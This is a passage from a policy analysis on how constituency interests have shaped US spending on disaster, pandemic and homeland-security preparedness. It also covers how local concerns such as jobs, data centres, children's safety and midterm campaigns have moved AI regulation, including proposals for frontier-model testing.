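Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. In their data, a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. Including savings in later cycles raises their estimate to about $15 per dollar spent, assuming 4% annual interest and defences that lose 6% of their value each year.

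Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, the first-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Even the low figure would repay the money within one cycle. The estimate is an average for projects the government chose to fund, however, and the next project on the list may save less.

The study measured how much voters reward presidents for preparedness, and a president can claim less credit for a particular dam than the local member of Congress can. Healy and Malhotra also looked briefly at Senate elections and found no reward for preparedness there either, but those estimates were too imprecise to show whether one exists.

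They also describe a possible exception. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. FEMA did not choose the communities at random, so something else may explain the gap. Even if voters did reward the programme, the new Bush administration still cancelled it in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

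### Voters who say they want prevention

Surveys are much more favourable to prevention. When Gilens and colleagues asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 whether they would put prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

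Referendum results offer some support. Gilens and colleagues found eleven general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. With only eleven cases, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so the safest conclusion is that disaster preparedness is about as popular as other referendum subjects.

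The two studies can both be right, because the survey told people what each governor had done, while real voters may never hear about a reinforced levee. In Arnold's terms, the problem would be traceability. The survey gives only limited support to the theory that voters distrust prevention spending, since respondents did not find the risk of misspending a compelling reason to prefer relief. Support for spending more fell after the pandemic, by 6.6 points for prevention and 3.0 points for relief between 2021 and 2023.

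Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found no sign that people who have lived through a disaster value preparedness more than others do, contrary to what an advocate might expect. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Respondents who had suffered a disaster, or who lived in a county with heavy past damage, gave no more to preparedness than anyone else.

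In one experiment, respondents allocated more money to disaster preparedness if they had read evidence that it works. Those who received no extra information allocated about $44 million. Those who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated about $5 million more, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In a second experiment, respondents considered a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Average support was about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and only about 5 points higher when it cost $2 million.

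For AI testing, these results favour explaining what the tests would achieve over stressing that the danger is local. Nobody has a figure for AI testing like the one for Katrina. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that information about past losses could raise support without any forecast of future ones, but there are no past losses from an AI catastrophe to report. State legislators surveyed for the paper said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief, although the public was equally interested in both.

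### Flu money in 2005

On 1 November 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic. By then the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected more than 120 people and killed more than 60. *Pandemic Influenza* (Lister, 2005), a briefing for Congress, compared the strain's severity to that of the 1918 flu. The virus had just reached Europe, and Hurricane Katrina had made people doubt the country's readiness for any disaster. A year earlier, a production failure at one plant had caused a national shortage of ordinary flu vaccine.

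The case for the money was therefore mostly a direct statement of the danger, helped by recent events. It also had a local side, since most of the request for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was to expand US vaccine production. Congress had already provided $10 million for sewer improvements so that the country's only plant making injectable flu vaccine could expand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007). The plant was in Pennsylvania, the home state of Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the HHS budget, though that may be a coincidence because there was no other plant to fund.

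Congress approved $3.8 billion in December 2005 and $2.3 billion the following June, about 85% of the request. Both sums were part of larger emergency bills that also paid for defence and hurricane recovery. The final instalment, $1.2 billion for 2008, never came. The Congressional Research Service gives the money that Congress set aside for pandemic flu at HHS:

| Fiscal year | Pandemic flu money for HHS |
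|---|---|
| 2004 | $50 million |
| 2005 | $182 million |
| 2006 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | $100 million |

Funding fell more sharply in 2007 than activity did, because HHS could spend the 2006 money over several years. But Congress also considered another $625 million in 2007 and provided none of it. Bush vetoed the first bill that contained the money, and Congress removed it from the second. When H1N1 swine flu spread in 2009, Congress agreed on $7.7 billion, much of it available only if the need arose.

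News of a dangerous virus explains these swings better than local benefits, which cannot account for them because the vaccine industry stayed in the same places throughout. Concern can fade even where a disaster has already happened. Healy and Malhotra cite polls in which 30% of New Orleans residents put levees and flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2% of the city's voters named them as the top concern in mid-2008. The second question was narrower, which accounts for part of the fall but probably not most of it.

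### The $65 billion plan

The next large request came on 3 September 2021, when the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years. COVID-19 had by then killed at least 642,000 Americans. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call* (2021), officials cited an estimate that the pandemic had cost the country $16 trillion and warned that a worse one could come within a decade. The plan would pay for itself if it cut the chance of an equally costly pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points.

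The officials also promised benefits that people would notice sooner, including better everyday public health and cheap at-home tests. But these benefits weren't tied to a particular place, and no member of Congress could point to a building that the plan would put up in their district.

The administration wanted at least $15 billion immediately, through a budget bill that Democrats could pass without Republican votes. President Biden had earlier proposed $30 billion, and during the summer Democrats discussed cutting that to as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. The first House version of the bill included $51.8 billion for preparedness and general public health together, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). Party leaders then halved the whole bill, and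 The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* put the preparedness money at $10 billion.

Even that plan did not become law. In December 2021 Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, whose vote Democrats needed, rejected the bill, citing inflation and the pandemic itself, as Fortune (2021) reported. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, kept the clean energy credits but dropped the pandemic plan.

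This is some evidence that a long-term measure is more likely to pass Congress when a constituency has a stake in it, because companies could already see what they would gain from the credits. It is far from proof, since climate change had mattered to Democratic voters and donors for decades and the two programmes differed in many other ways. Still, the journalist Eric Levitz had that summer predicted the pandemic plan's weakness. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2021), he argued that the victims of the next virus do not know who they are and so cannot telephone Congress, whereas the AARP, a large lobby for older Americans, would complain at once if Democrats instead dropped new dental benefits for older people.

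In March 2022, local interests worked against pandemic spending. House leaders had put $15.6 billion for COVID-19 into a large spending bill, to be paid for partly with relief money that state governments were expecting. Members from those states objected, and the leaders took the COVID-19 money out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *End of COVID funds?* (2022), 36 Republican senators separately demanded a full account of some $6 trillion in earlier pandemic spending before they would consider more. They resembled the suspicious voters in Gailmard and Patty's model, and a new list of local benefits would not have met their demand.

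### Preparedness in 2025 and 2026

The main US preparedness law is the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), a blog post from the preparedness agency within HHS, traces the Act and two earlier laws to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to Hurricane Katrina. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and parts of it lapsed in September 2023. Renewal was still stalled in March 2024, when Axios (2024) reported on a spending package that added $65 million for the office that develops vaccines and treatments with industry and $15 million for the national medical stockpile. The package also took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money.

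In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the Department of Health and Human Services budget by $33 billion, or 26%. Hola America News' *Congress Rejects Trump Plan to Cut $33 Billion* reports that the plan would have closed the preparedness programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on the grounds that states could do the work better. A House subcommittee backed a $1.7 billion cut to the CDC, but a Senate committee kept the agency's emergency preparedness grants at $735 million, according to AzPHA's *Senate Committee Pushes Back Against Public Health Cuts in FY26 Spending Bill* (2025). CT Mirror (2026) reported that the final bill rejected nearly all the major cuts.

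The grants go to health departments in every state, so nearly every member had a local programme to protect. That may have helped, although Congress also refused deep cuts to medical research and heating aid in the same bill. Local support has not made the grants grow, either. They exceeded $900 million a year in the early 2000s and have since lost more than half their value after inflation.

On 24 November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new preparedness bill in the House. That month ASPR made the case for the 2006 law with a local story, *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026), which describes how a typhoon flooded one of the two dialysis centres on Saipan, a US island in the Pacific. The other centre took in its patients and then lost power. Federal coordinators, who had already worked with health officials in the region, helped the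 centre get one of the island's few generators. No patient died, although five days without dialysis can be life-threatening.

The story makes preparation visible by describing a disaster that nearly happened and patients who know what they were spared. An AI testing office could do something similar by publishing an account of a dangerous flaw that it found and the developer fixed. However, the example is an odd choice for appealing to legislators' interest in their own constituencies, because Saipan is in the Northern Mariana Islands, whose delegate cannot vote on the final passage of bills in the House.

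### Vaccine plants in three states

In June 2012 HHS announced about $400 million for three centres that would develop and make vaccines in an emergency. Texas A&M University would lead one in College Station, Texas. Emergent BioSolutions would run another in Baltimore, Maryland, and the drug company Novartis would run a third in Holly Springs, North Carolina. The contracts could last up to 25 years. The Texas and Maryland centres each had to be able to produce 50 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine within four months.

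This procurement had obvious local benefits. John Sharp, the chancellor of the Texas A&M system, called the award the biggest federal grant to reach Texas since NASA. Local leaders hoped it would anchor a "biocorridor" of laboratories and factories with thousands of jobs. Baltimore would get a larger plant, and Holly Springs would get more work for a factory the government had already spent heavily to help build. A member of Congress could visit any of the three sites and claim credit years before a pandemic tested them.

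In 2020, HHS ordered $628 million of work and reserved capacity from Emergent, whose Baltimore plant made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, a Johnson & Johnson laboratory in the Netherlands found that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated the company's own vaccine at the plant, ruining up to 15 million doses. Regulators stopped production that April, though they later released some batches. The government ended the contract in November 2021. In May 2022, House investigators reported that quality failures at the plant had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

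In Texas, HHS paid $265 million to reserve space at a plant, mainly for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. Regulators did not authorise that vaccine until July 2022, so the reserved space supplied no Novavax doses for Americans in the first two years of the pandemic. The delay was partly Novavax's fault, not the plant's. The North Carolina plant, which the Australian company CSL had bought in 2015, kept making flu vaccine and made no COVID-19 vaccine.

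North Carolina's plant had an advantage over the others because it sold a product every winter, which gave its staff constant practice and the company a reason to maintain the factory. But it was built for flu, and the pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, so the plant's main purpose went untested.

The local stake helped get the centres built, and their regions received investment whether or not the centres could deliver. It did not save the Baltimore contract after the plant failed publicly. Doses can travel, so location mattered less than reliable production, which a legislator cannot judge from a ribbon-cutting in the district. The equivalent mistake in AI testing would be to judge a laboratory by its address or number of staff instead of by whether it can find faults that others have deliberately hidden in a model.

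### Security money for every state

After 11 September 2001, security spending grew quickly while protection against natural disasters shrank. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. With grants to fire departments included, the total rose from $1.75 to $3.55, but most of those grants were related to terrorism. Equipment bought with the grants could also help in a flood, but it did not strengthen the levees in New Orleans before Katrina.

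The Patriot Act of 2001 guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the main homeland security grant programme, whatever its size or risk. These guarantees, along with smaller ones for the territories, used up about 40% of the money, and officials divided the rest by population. Every senator could therefore announce a grant, including those from states that few people regarded as likely targets.

A comparison of Wyoming and New York shows the effect. If the programme has $1 billion to distribute, each state first receives $7.5 million. The remaining $600 million, divided among the roughly 294 million people living in the country at the time, comes to $2.04 each.

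| | Wyoming | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.5 million | 19.2 million |
| Guaranteed money per person | $15.00 | $0.39 |
| Population-based money per person | $2.04 | $2.04 |
| Total per person | $17.04 | $2.43 |

Wyoming gets seven times as much per person as New York, the state that suffered the deadliest attack. This ratio would be the same whatever the programme's size. New York also received money from a separate programme for high-risk cities, so the ratio does not reflect all its security funding.

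The 9/11 Commission criticised this system in its final report in July 2004. It recommended distributing the money based only on risk and vulnerability, put New York and Washington at the top of any list, and warned Congress not to treat the grants as a pork barrel. The minimum had a reasonable defence, since every state needs some emergency equipment and attackers may choose an unprotected place. The Commission acknowledged the first point but did not think it justified distributing federal money this way.

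In 2006, officials began dividing the remaining money by risk instead of population. A 2007 law then lowered the guaranteed share in stages, from 0.75% to 0.35% by 2012. With the same $1 billion, Wyoming's minimum falls to $3.5 million, or $7 per person. If New York received a tenth of the total because of its risk, it would get $5.21 per person, still less than Wyoming. The reform moved a good deal of money to places at higher risk, but small states have two senators each, and Congress kept the minimum.

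The programme for high-risk cities came under similar pressure. It began with seven cities in 2003 and grew to more than sixty by 2010. Congress then pressed for a shorter list, and officials cut it by half. Congress also cut the main state programme by more than 80%, from about $1.7 billion in 2004 to about $300 million in 2012, even though every state was guaranteed a grant.

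## Jobs, data centres and children's safety in AI politics

Since 2025, senators have proposed counting the jobs AI replaces, towns have banned data centres, and members of both parties have invoked children and musicians to defend state AI laws. Many of the people behind these efforts cared about the local harm itself and were not using it to raise long-term risk. Their record still shows how far local concerns can move AI policy. Whether a measure also reduces long-term risk depends on what it requires.

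### Counting layoffs

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many workers they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for that reason. The department would publish the totals.

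This bill is attractive to legislators because it costs employers little and would give its sponsors a new figure to announce several times a year. But it is hard to decide which layoffs AI caused. If the car-parts plant buys an AI inspection system in the same month that it loses its largest customer, and then lays off 100 people, its managers choose which cause to report. They might blame AI to impress investors, or the loss of the customer to avoid a quarrel with the union.

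The bill does not require developers to test a model or delay a release (Hawley addressed testing in a separate bill). The layoff figures it collects could give some warning, since a sudden wave of layoffs among programmers might mean that AI was also taking over AI research. But employers would report layoffs after they had started using the systems, and a loss of control might begin with a model that no employer had bought yet.

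In March 2026 the four co-chairs of the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote to a new House Democratic commission on AI, asking for stronger bargaining rights, union involvement in decisions about AI at work, and limits on harmful uses in the workplace. They also urged the government to use its purchasing power to model responsible use, and opposed any federal law that would override state AI laws. The letter does not mention catastrophic risk, but it uses evidence from that debate, citing Gallup's poll on AI safety and data security to show that voters want AI regulation. The respondents might have had worker protection in mind, or several other things.

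The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces a second letter, from a coalition led by the institute, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation and two other groups. The letter asks Congress to treat federal AI law as a floor that states may build on. Most of the 42 signers are unions and civil rights or consumer groups, but the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, which campaign on catastrophic risk, also signed. They had a sound reason to do so, because the freedom that lets states protect warehouse workers would also let them regulate frontier models. The only harms the letter describes are discrimination, surveillance, lost privacy and economic insecurity. Granting all its specific requests for workers would do nothing about loss of control, except leave states room to act.

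### Maps of exposed jobs

Advocates who want to present job losses as a local concern can now quote a figure for a legislator's own state or county. In *The Iceberg Index* (2025), Ayush Chopra and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory modelled 151 million American workers. They broke occupations down into skills, identified the skills that existing AI tools can perform, and added up the wages tied to them. In computing and technology jobs, where AI use is already visible, those wages came to 2.2% of all US wages, or about $211 billion. Including administrative, financial and professional work raised the figure to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion, spread across every state.

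This suits legislators because a senator from a state with no technology industry learns that the state is exposed too. DeAndrea Salvador, a state senator in North Carolina, worked with the researchers on the project. But Chopra and colleagues warn that the index measures what AI could technically do and does not forecast how many people will lose their jobs, or when.

Suppose the House member's district has 350,000 workers who all earn the same, and its exposure matches the national 11.7%. Multiplying the two gives about 41,000, which a press release could easily call 41,000 threatened jobs. Yet the index adds together slices of many jobs, and a clerk whose software can do 12% of her work still has the other 88% to do. Now suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of the district's employers adopt the tools within five years, that they use them for half of the exposed work, and that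 half of the time saved leads to job cuts, while the rest goes into producing more. The loss is then

41,000 × ¼ × ½ × ½ ≈ 2,600 jobs,

or one-sixteenth of the headline figure. It could be zero if cheaper services attracted enough new customers. It could also be much higher, because the tools will improve and the exposed share will grow with them.

An advocate who tells the member that AI will take 41,000 local jobs is therefore making a claim the map does not support, and the next employment report may embarrass them both. The map is also a poor guide to long-term risk, because it scores a farming district lower than a district full of insurance offices, although a loss of control over AI would endanger both equally.

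### Data centres on the ballot

Of the local disputes over AI, the one over data centres has the most voters behind it. Data centres bring construction work and property tax, but residents worry about their water and electricity use, the land they cover, and the noise of cooling systems and generators, Trapnell (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which covered a September poll.

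On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC described all of them as restrictions on construction, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a fuller breakdown for the election reference site Ballotpedia, reports that 13 would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Voters rejected all 13.

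| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 |
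| Rejected a review requirement (the industry's one win) | 1 |

The industry won one of the 41 votes, in Harwood, North Dakota, where the defeated proposal would only have required a review of certain developments. The 40 results against the industry were less uniform than the total suggests, since nine of them, including all seven in Illinois, had no legal force. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Communities seldom organise a ballot measure unless a project has already angered people, so the towns that voted are not representative of the country.

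The approved rules are about size, place and money. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Grove City, also in Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that exceed 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and Perry requires financial guarantees from developers of very large sites that seek certain tax breaks. None of the rules Bonatesta describes depends on what the computers will do, so a company that stores hospital records faces the same limits in a town as one that trains a frontier model.

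A developer could also resolve all the residents' complaints without reducing the long-term risk. It could pay for its own power plant, recycle its cooling water, quiet its generators and still train the same model. Perry's guarantee is sensible protection for local taxpayers, but as a response to the danger of advanced AI it would be a substitute measure, like a retraining grant.

### Whether a blocked site slows frontier AI

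A ban could still reduce the risk by accident if it left developers short of computing power. That depends largely on whether they have other sites. A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can try the next county, another state or another country, and may choose a place with weaker oversight. The November votes are a month old, so nobody can yet know where the blocked projects will go.

Even computing power that developers never replace may buy little time, because they have been adding it so quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold each year. If it grows by a factor of g each year, losing a share x of it for good sets developers back by

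ln(1 / (1 − x)) / ln(g) years.

If computing capacity is growing fourfold each year, permanently losing 10% of it causes a delay of about four weeks, and losing half causes a delay of six months. If growth has slowed to a doubling each year, the delays are about eight weeks and a year. The 25-megawatt limits would apply to the largest sites, since OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned to use about 1,200 megawatts. But a few dozen towns would delay the industry by even a few months only if they blocked a large part of its construction and companies did not build replacements elsewhere.

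The average may mislead when a developer has only one site large enough for its next training run, with the power line and chips already on order. Losing that site could delay the developer by a year or more. Opposition could also spread beyond individual towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A statewide ban would leave developers fewer places to build, and a national ban fewer still, although both would also delay data centres meant for ordinary computing.

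Someone who wants AI to slow down might reasonably welcome those bans, but the House member cannot do much about them, since councils and states usually decide what people may build. The member can oppose the half-built data centre in a speech, which is an easy form of position taking, and then vote either way on the testing amendment without contradicting the speech.

### Children, musicians and the 99 to 1 vote

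In the summer of 2025, local concerns helped defeat a measure that would have blocked nearly all state AI rules, including those on frontier models. The House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its budget bill, which also cut the clean energy credits. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium so that states would lose access to certain federal broadband money if they enforced such laws.

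Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had objected on behalf of musicians. Her state passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect singers against AI copies of their voices. On 29 June 2025 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. These laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

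Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate approved the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. In a statement afterwards, Cantwell praised state laws against robocalls and deepfakes and state rules for self-driving cars. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress had refused to sell out children and local communities. None of the three senators mentioned loss of control or human extinction in these statements.

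The margin exaggerates how many senators shared these concerns. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and others probably saw no point in defending it after that. Seventeen Republican governors had also written to Congress to defend the authority of the states, an argument that didn't depend on protecting children or musicians. Because the amendment got a separate vote, a Republican could side with the governors and still support the rest of President Trump's bill, an option that defenders of the clean energy credits did not have.

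Concern for children and creators was still decisive, because the deal broke down over whether the exemptions really protected them. The moratorium's failure also helped people worried about catastrophe, since it left states free to pass frontier safety laws, as California did that September. This is the best example so far of a local concern helping with a long-term risk. It worked because the moratorium was so broad that anyone who wanted to save one kind of state law had a reason to oppose all of it.

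If the compromise had included a firmer exemption for children and musicians, Blackburn might have kept to the deal. It would then have preserved laws on deepfakes while blocking frontier safety laws for five years. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, followed the same pattern. It directed officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but with exemptions for state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchasing and use of AI. It did not require an exemption for laws on catastrophic risk. The three exempted subjects are among those advocates most often use to present AI risk as a local concern.

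The child safety laws that survive do little directly about long-term AI risk. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours to take a break. It sets a useful precedent by making companies answer for how their products behave. But it covers only companion chatbots, so it would not apply to a far more dangerous model that a developer could build for its own researchers.

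### Whether AI decided a race in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs tried to make AI matter in the midterm elections. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

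The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's frontier safety law, sought the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules had two candidates to choose from. His loss therefore doesn't show that voters punished him for regulating AI. Nor does it show that industry spending decided the race, since the side with less money won.

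In the general election, Leading the Future spent more supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than any other candidate in a competitive race. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign, called his opponent Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

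These victories came in a strong year for Democrats, who took control of Congress and gained at least 262 state legislative seats. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. A national swing towards Democrats would produce that result regardless of what the committees spent. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, yet it had spent $960,000 on a Republican in Alabama who also lost.

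Spending totals are no better as evidence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losing candidates, but it combines the two industries' figures. Of the $74.7 million White had counted on the losing side by the morning after the election, about $64 million was cryptocurrency money in Ohio. The AI committees mostly avoided close contests in the autumn, and a committee that backs safe candidates can report a high success rate without having changed any result. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

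Colorado's 8th district is a more plausible case for the safety side. Democrat Manny Rutinel defeated the Republican incumbent there. Public First's network had spent $600,000 against the incumbent, and another committee focused on AI regulation had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win his primary. But a Democratic challenger in a competitive seat had a good chance that year even without this spending.

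CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one, and large majorities opposed having one in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but that doesn't show that the issue influenced their votes. If Democrats won 53% of the vote, for example, 53% of opponents would have voted Democratic even if views on data centres had no effect. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues combined.

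The evidence does not show that AI decided the outcome of any race. It may have done so somewhere, since almost any factor can decide a close race. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the vote swing in places with a disputed data centre with the swing in similar places without one, as they have done for clean energy factories.

Legislators' beliefs about the election may matter more than what happened. Like the members Mayhew described, they may act on a shared belief about voters without much proof. If members of the next Congress decide that Husted lost his seat because of data centres, they will be careful about that issue. These campaigns would give them no reason to fear voting against testing frontier models. The Bores race came closest to testing whether voters would punish such a vote, and the state's best-known advocate of frontier regulation lost it.

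### What makes AI partisan

Any local concern an advocate chooses will bring its existing supporters and opponents into the debate. Jacobson and colleagues studied this process using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states from late 2021 and early 2022, and four case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which established policy field they attach it to. Because AI affects so many fields, advocates can look for the one where they have the most support, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Translating long-term AI risk into a local concern is a form of subsystem shopping.

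Idaho's experience shows that reframing a bill can help it pass but can also weaken it. A 2019 bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem, so the Republican sponsor began to stress transparency instead. The legislature dropped the bias requirement and passed the rest unanimously. In Illinois, a bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews passed in 2019 with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans may have accepted it because it was weak.

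The witnesses also mattered. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition, the police were divided, and some Republicans voted yes. Established industries that AI threatens can also persuade Republicans to support regulation. Bail companies, which stood to lose business if courts relied on the software, helped Idaho's bill, and Blackburn's defence of Tennessee's musicians fits this pattern.

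On this account, jobs are a risky frame to use with a Republican member. The Labor Caucus wrote its letter to Democrats, "as Democrats", and tied AI to union rights, on which the parties have disagreed for generations. The survey is only weak evidence of such a divide. In it, 30% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of automating work outweighed its benefits, but only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so the 12-point gap could easily be chance. The divide over police use of AI was much clearer, at 51% against 18%.

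The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and they did so before ChatGPT existed. The case studies also leave out every bill that failed, and partisan conflict may have done the most damage to those bills. Two of the survey's findings still bear directly on the testing amendment. Support for requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products was 45%, with no significant difference between the parties. Support for building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. The amendment does both, so a Republican member might accept the tests but object to the office. No argument about local jobs would remove that objection, but letting approved outside laboratories do the testing might.

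## Security and procurement arguments in AI politics

A Republican who objects to a new AI testing office may still agree to fund the same work at the Department of Defense. Security gives legislators more ways to act before an election than most subjects do. Both chambers have committees on the armed forces and homeland security that can question officials and companies in private. Members can assign new duties under a large existing budget. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act, which sets military policy, every year since the early 1960s. A provision that would stall on its own can pass as part of this bill, which party leaders feel obliged to finish.

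Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By mid-October, however, the full House had passed the defence bill for 2027 and a Senate committee had approved its own version, as Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Members and advocates therefore try to add AI measures to the defence bill. The Congressional Record's *TEXT OF AMENDMENTS* includes a proposal from Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, for collaboration on AI security risks. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges members to use the same bill to limit how the armed forces use AI.

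However, much of what members call security is national. If a hostile state steals a model from a Californian company, voters in the car-parts district may never notice. Security becomes a constituency concern only when the likely target is something like the local hospital or power grid. Members may respond to national threats anyway, because they regard defence as part of their job and expect to be blamed if they vote against protection and an attack follows.

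### A roundtable and a demonstration

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members' very different worries. Min, a California Democrat, warned that members' constituents would feel the effects very soon. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what districts could do to attract AI firms. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" in the AI race.

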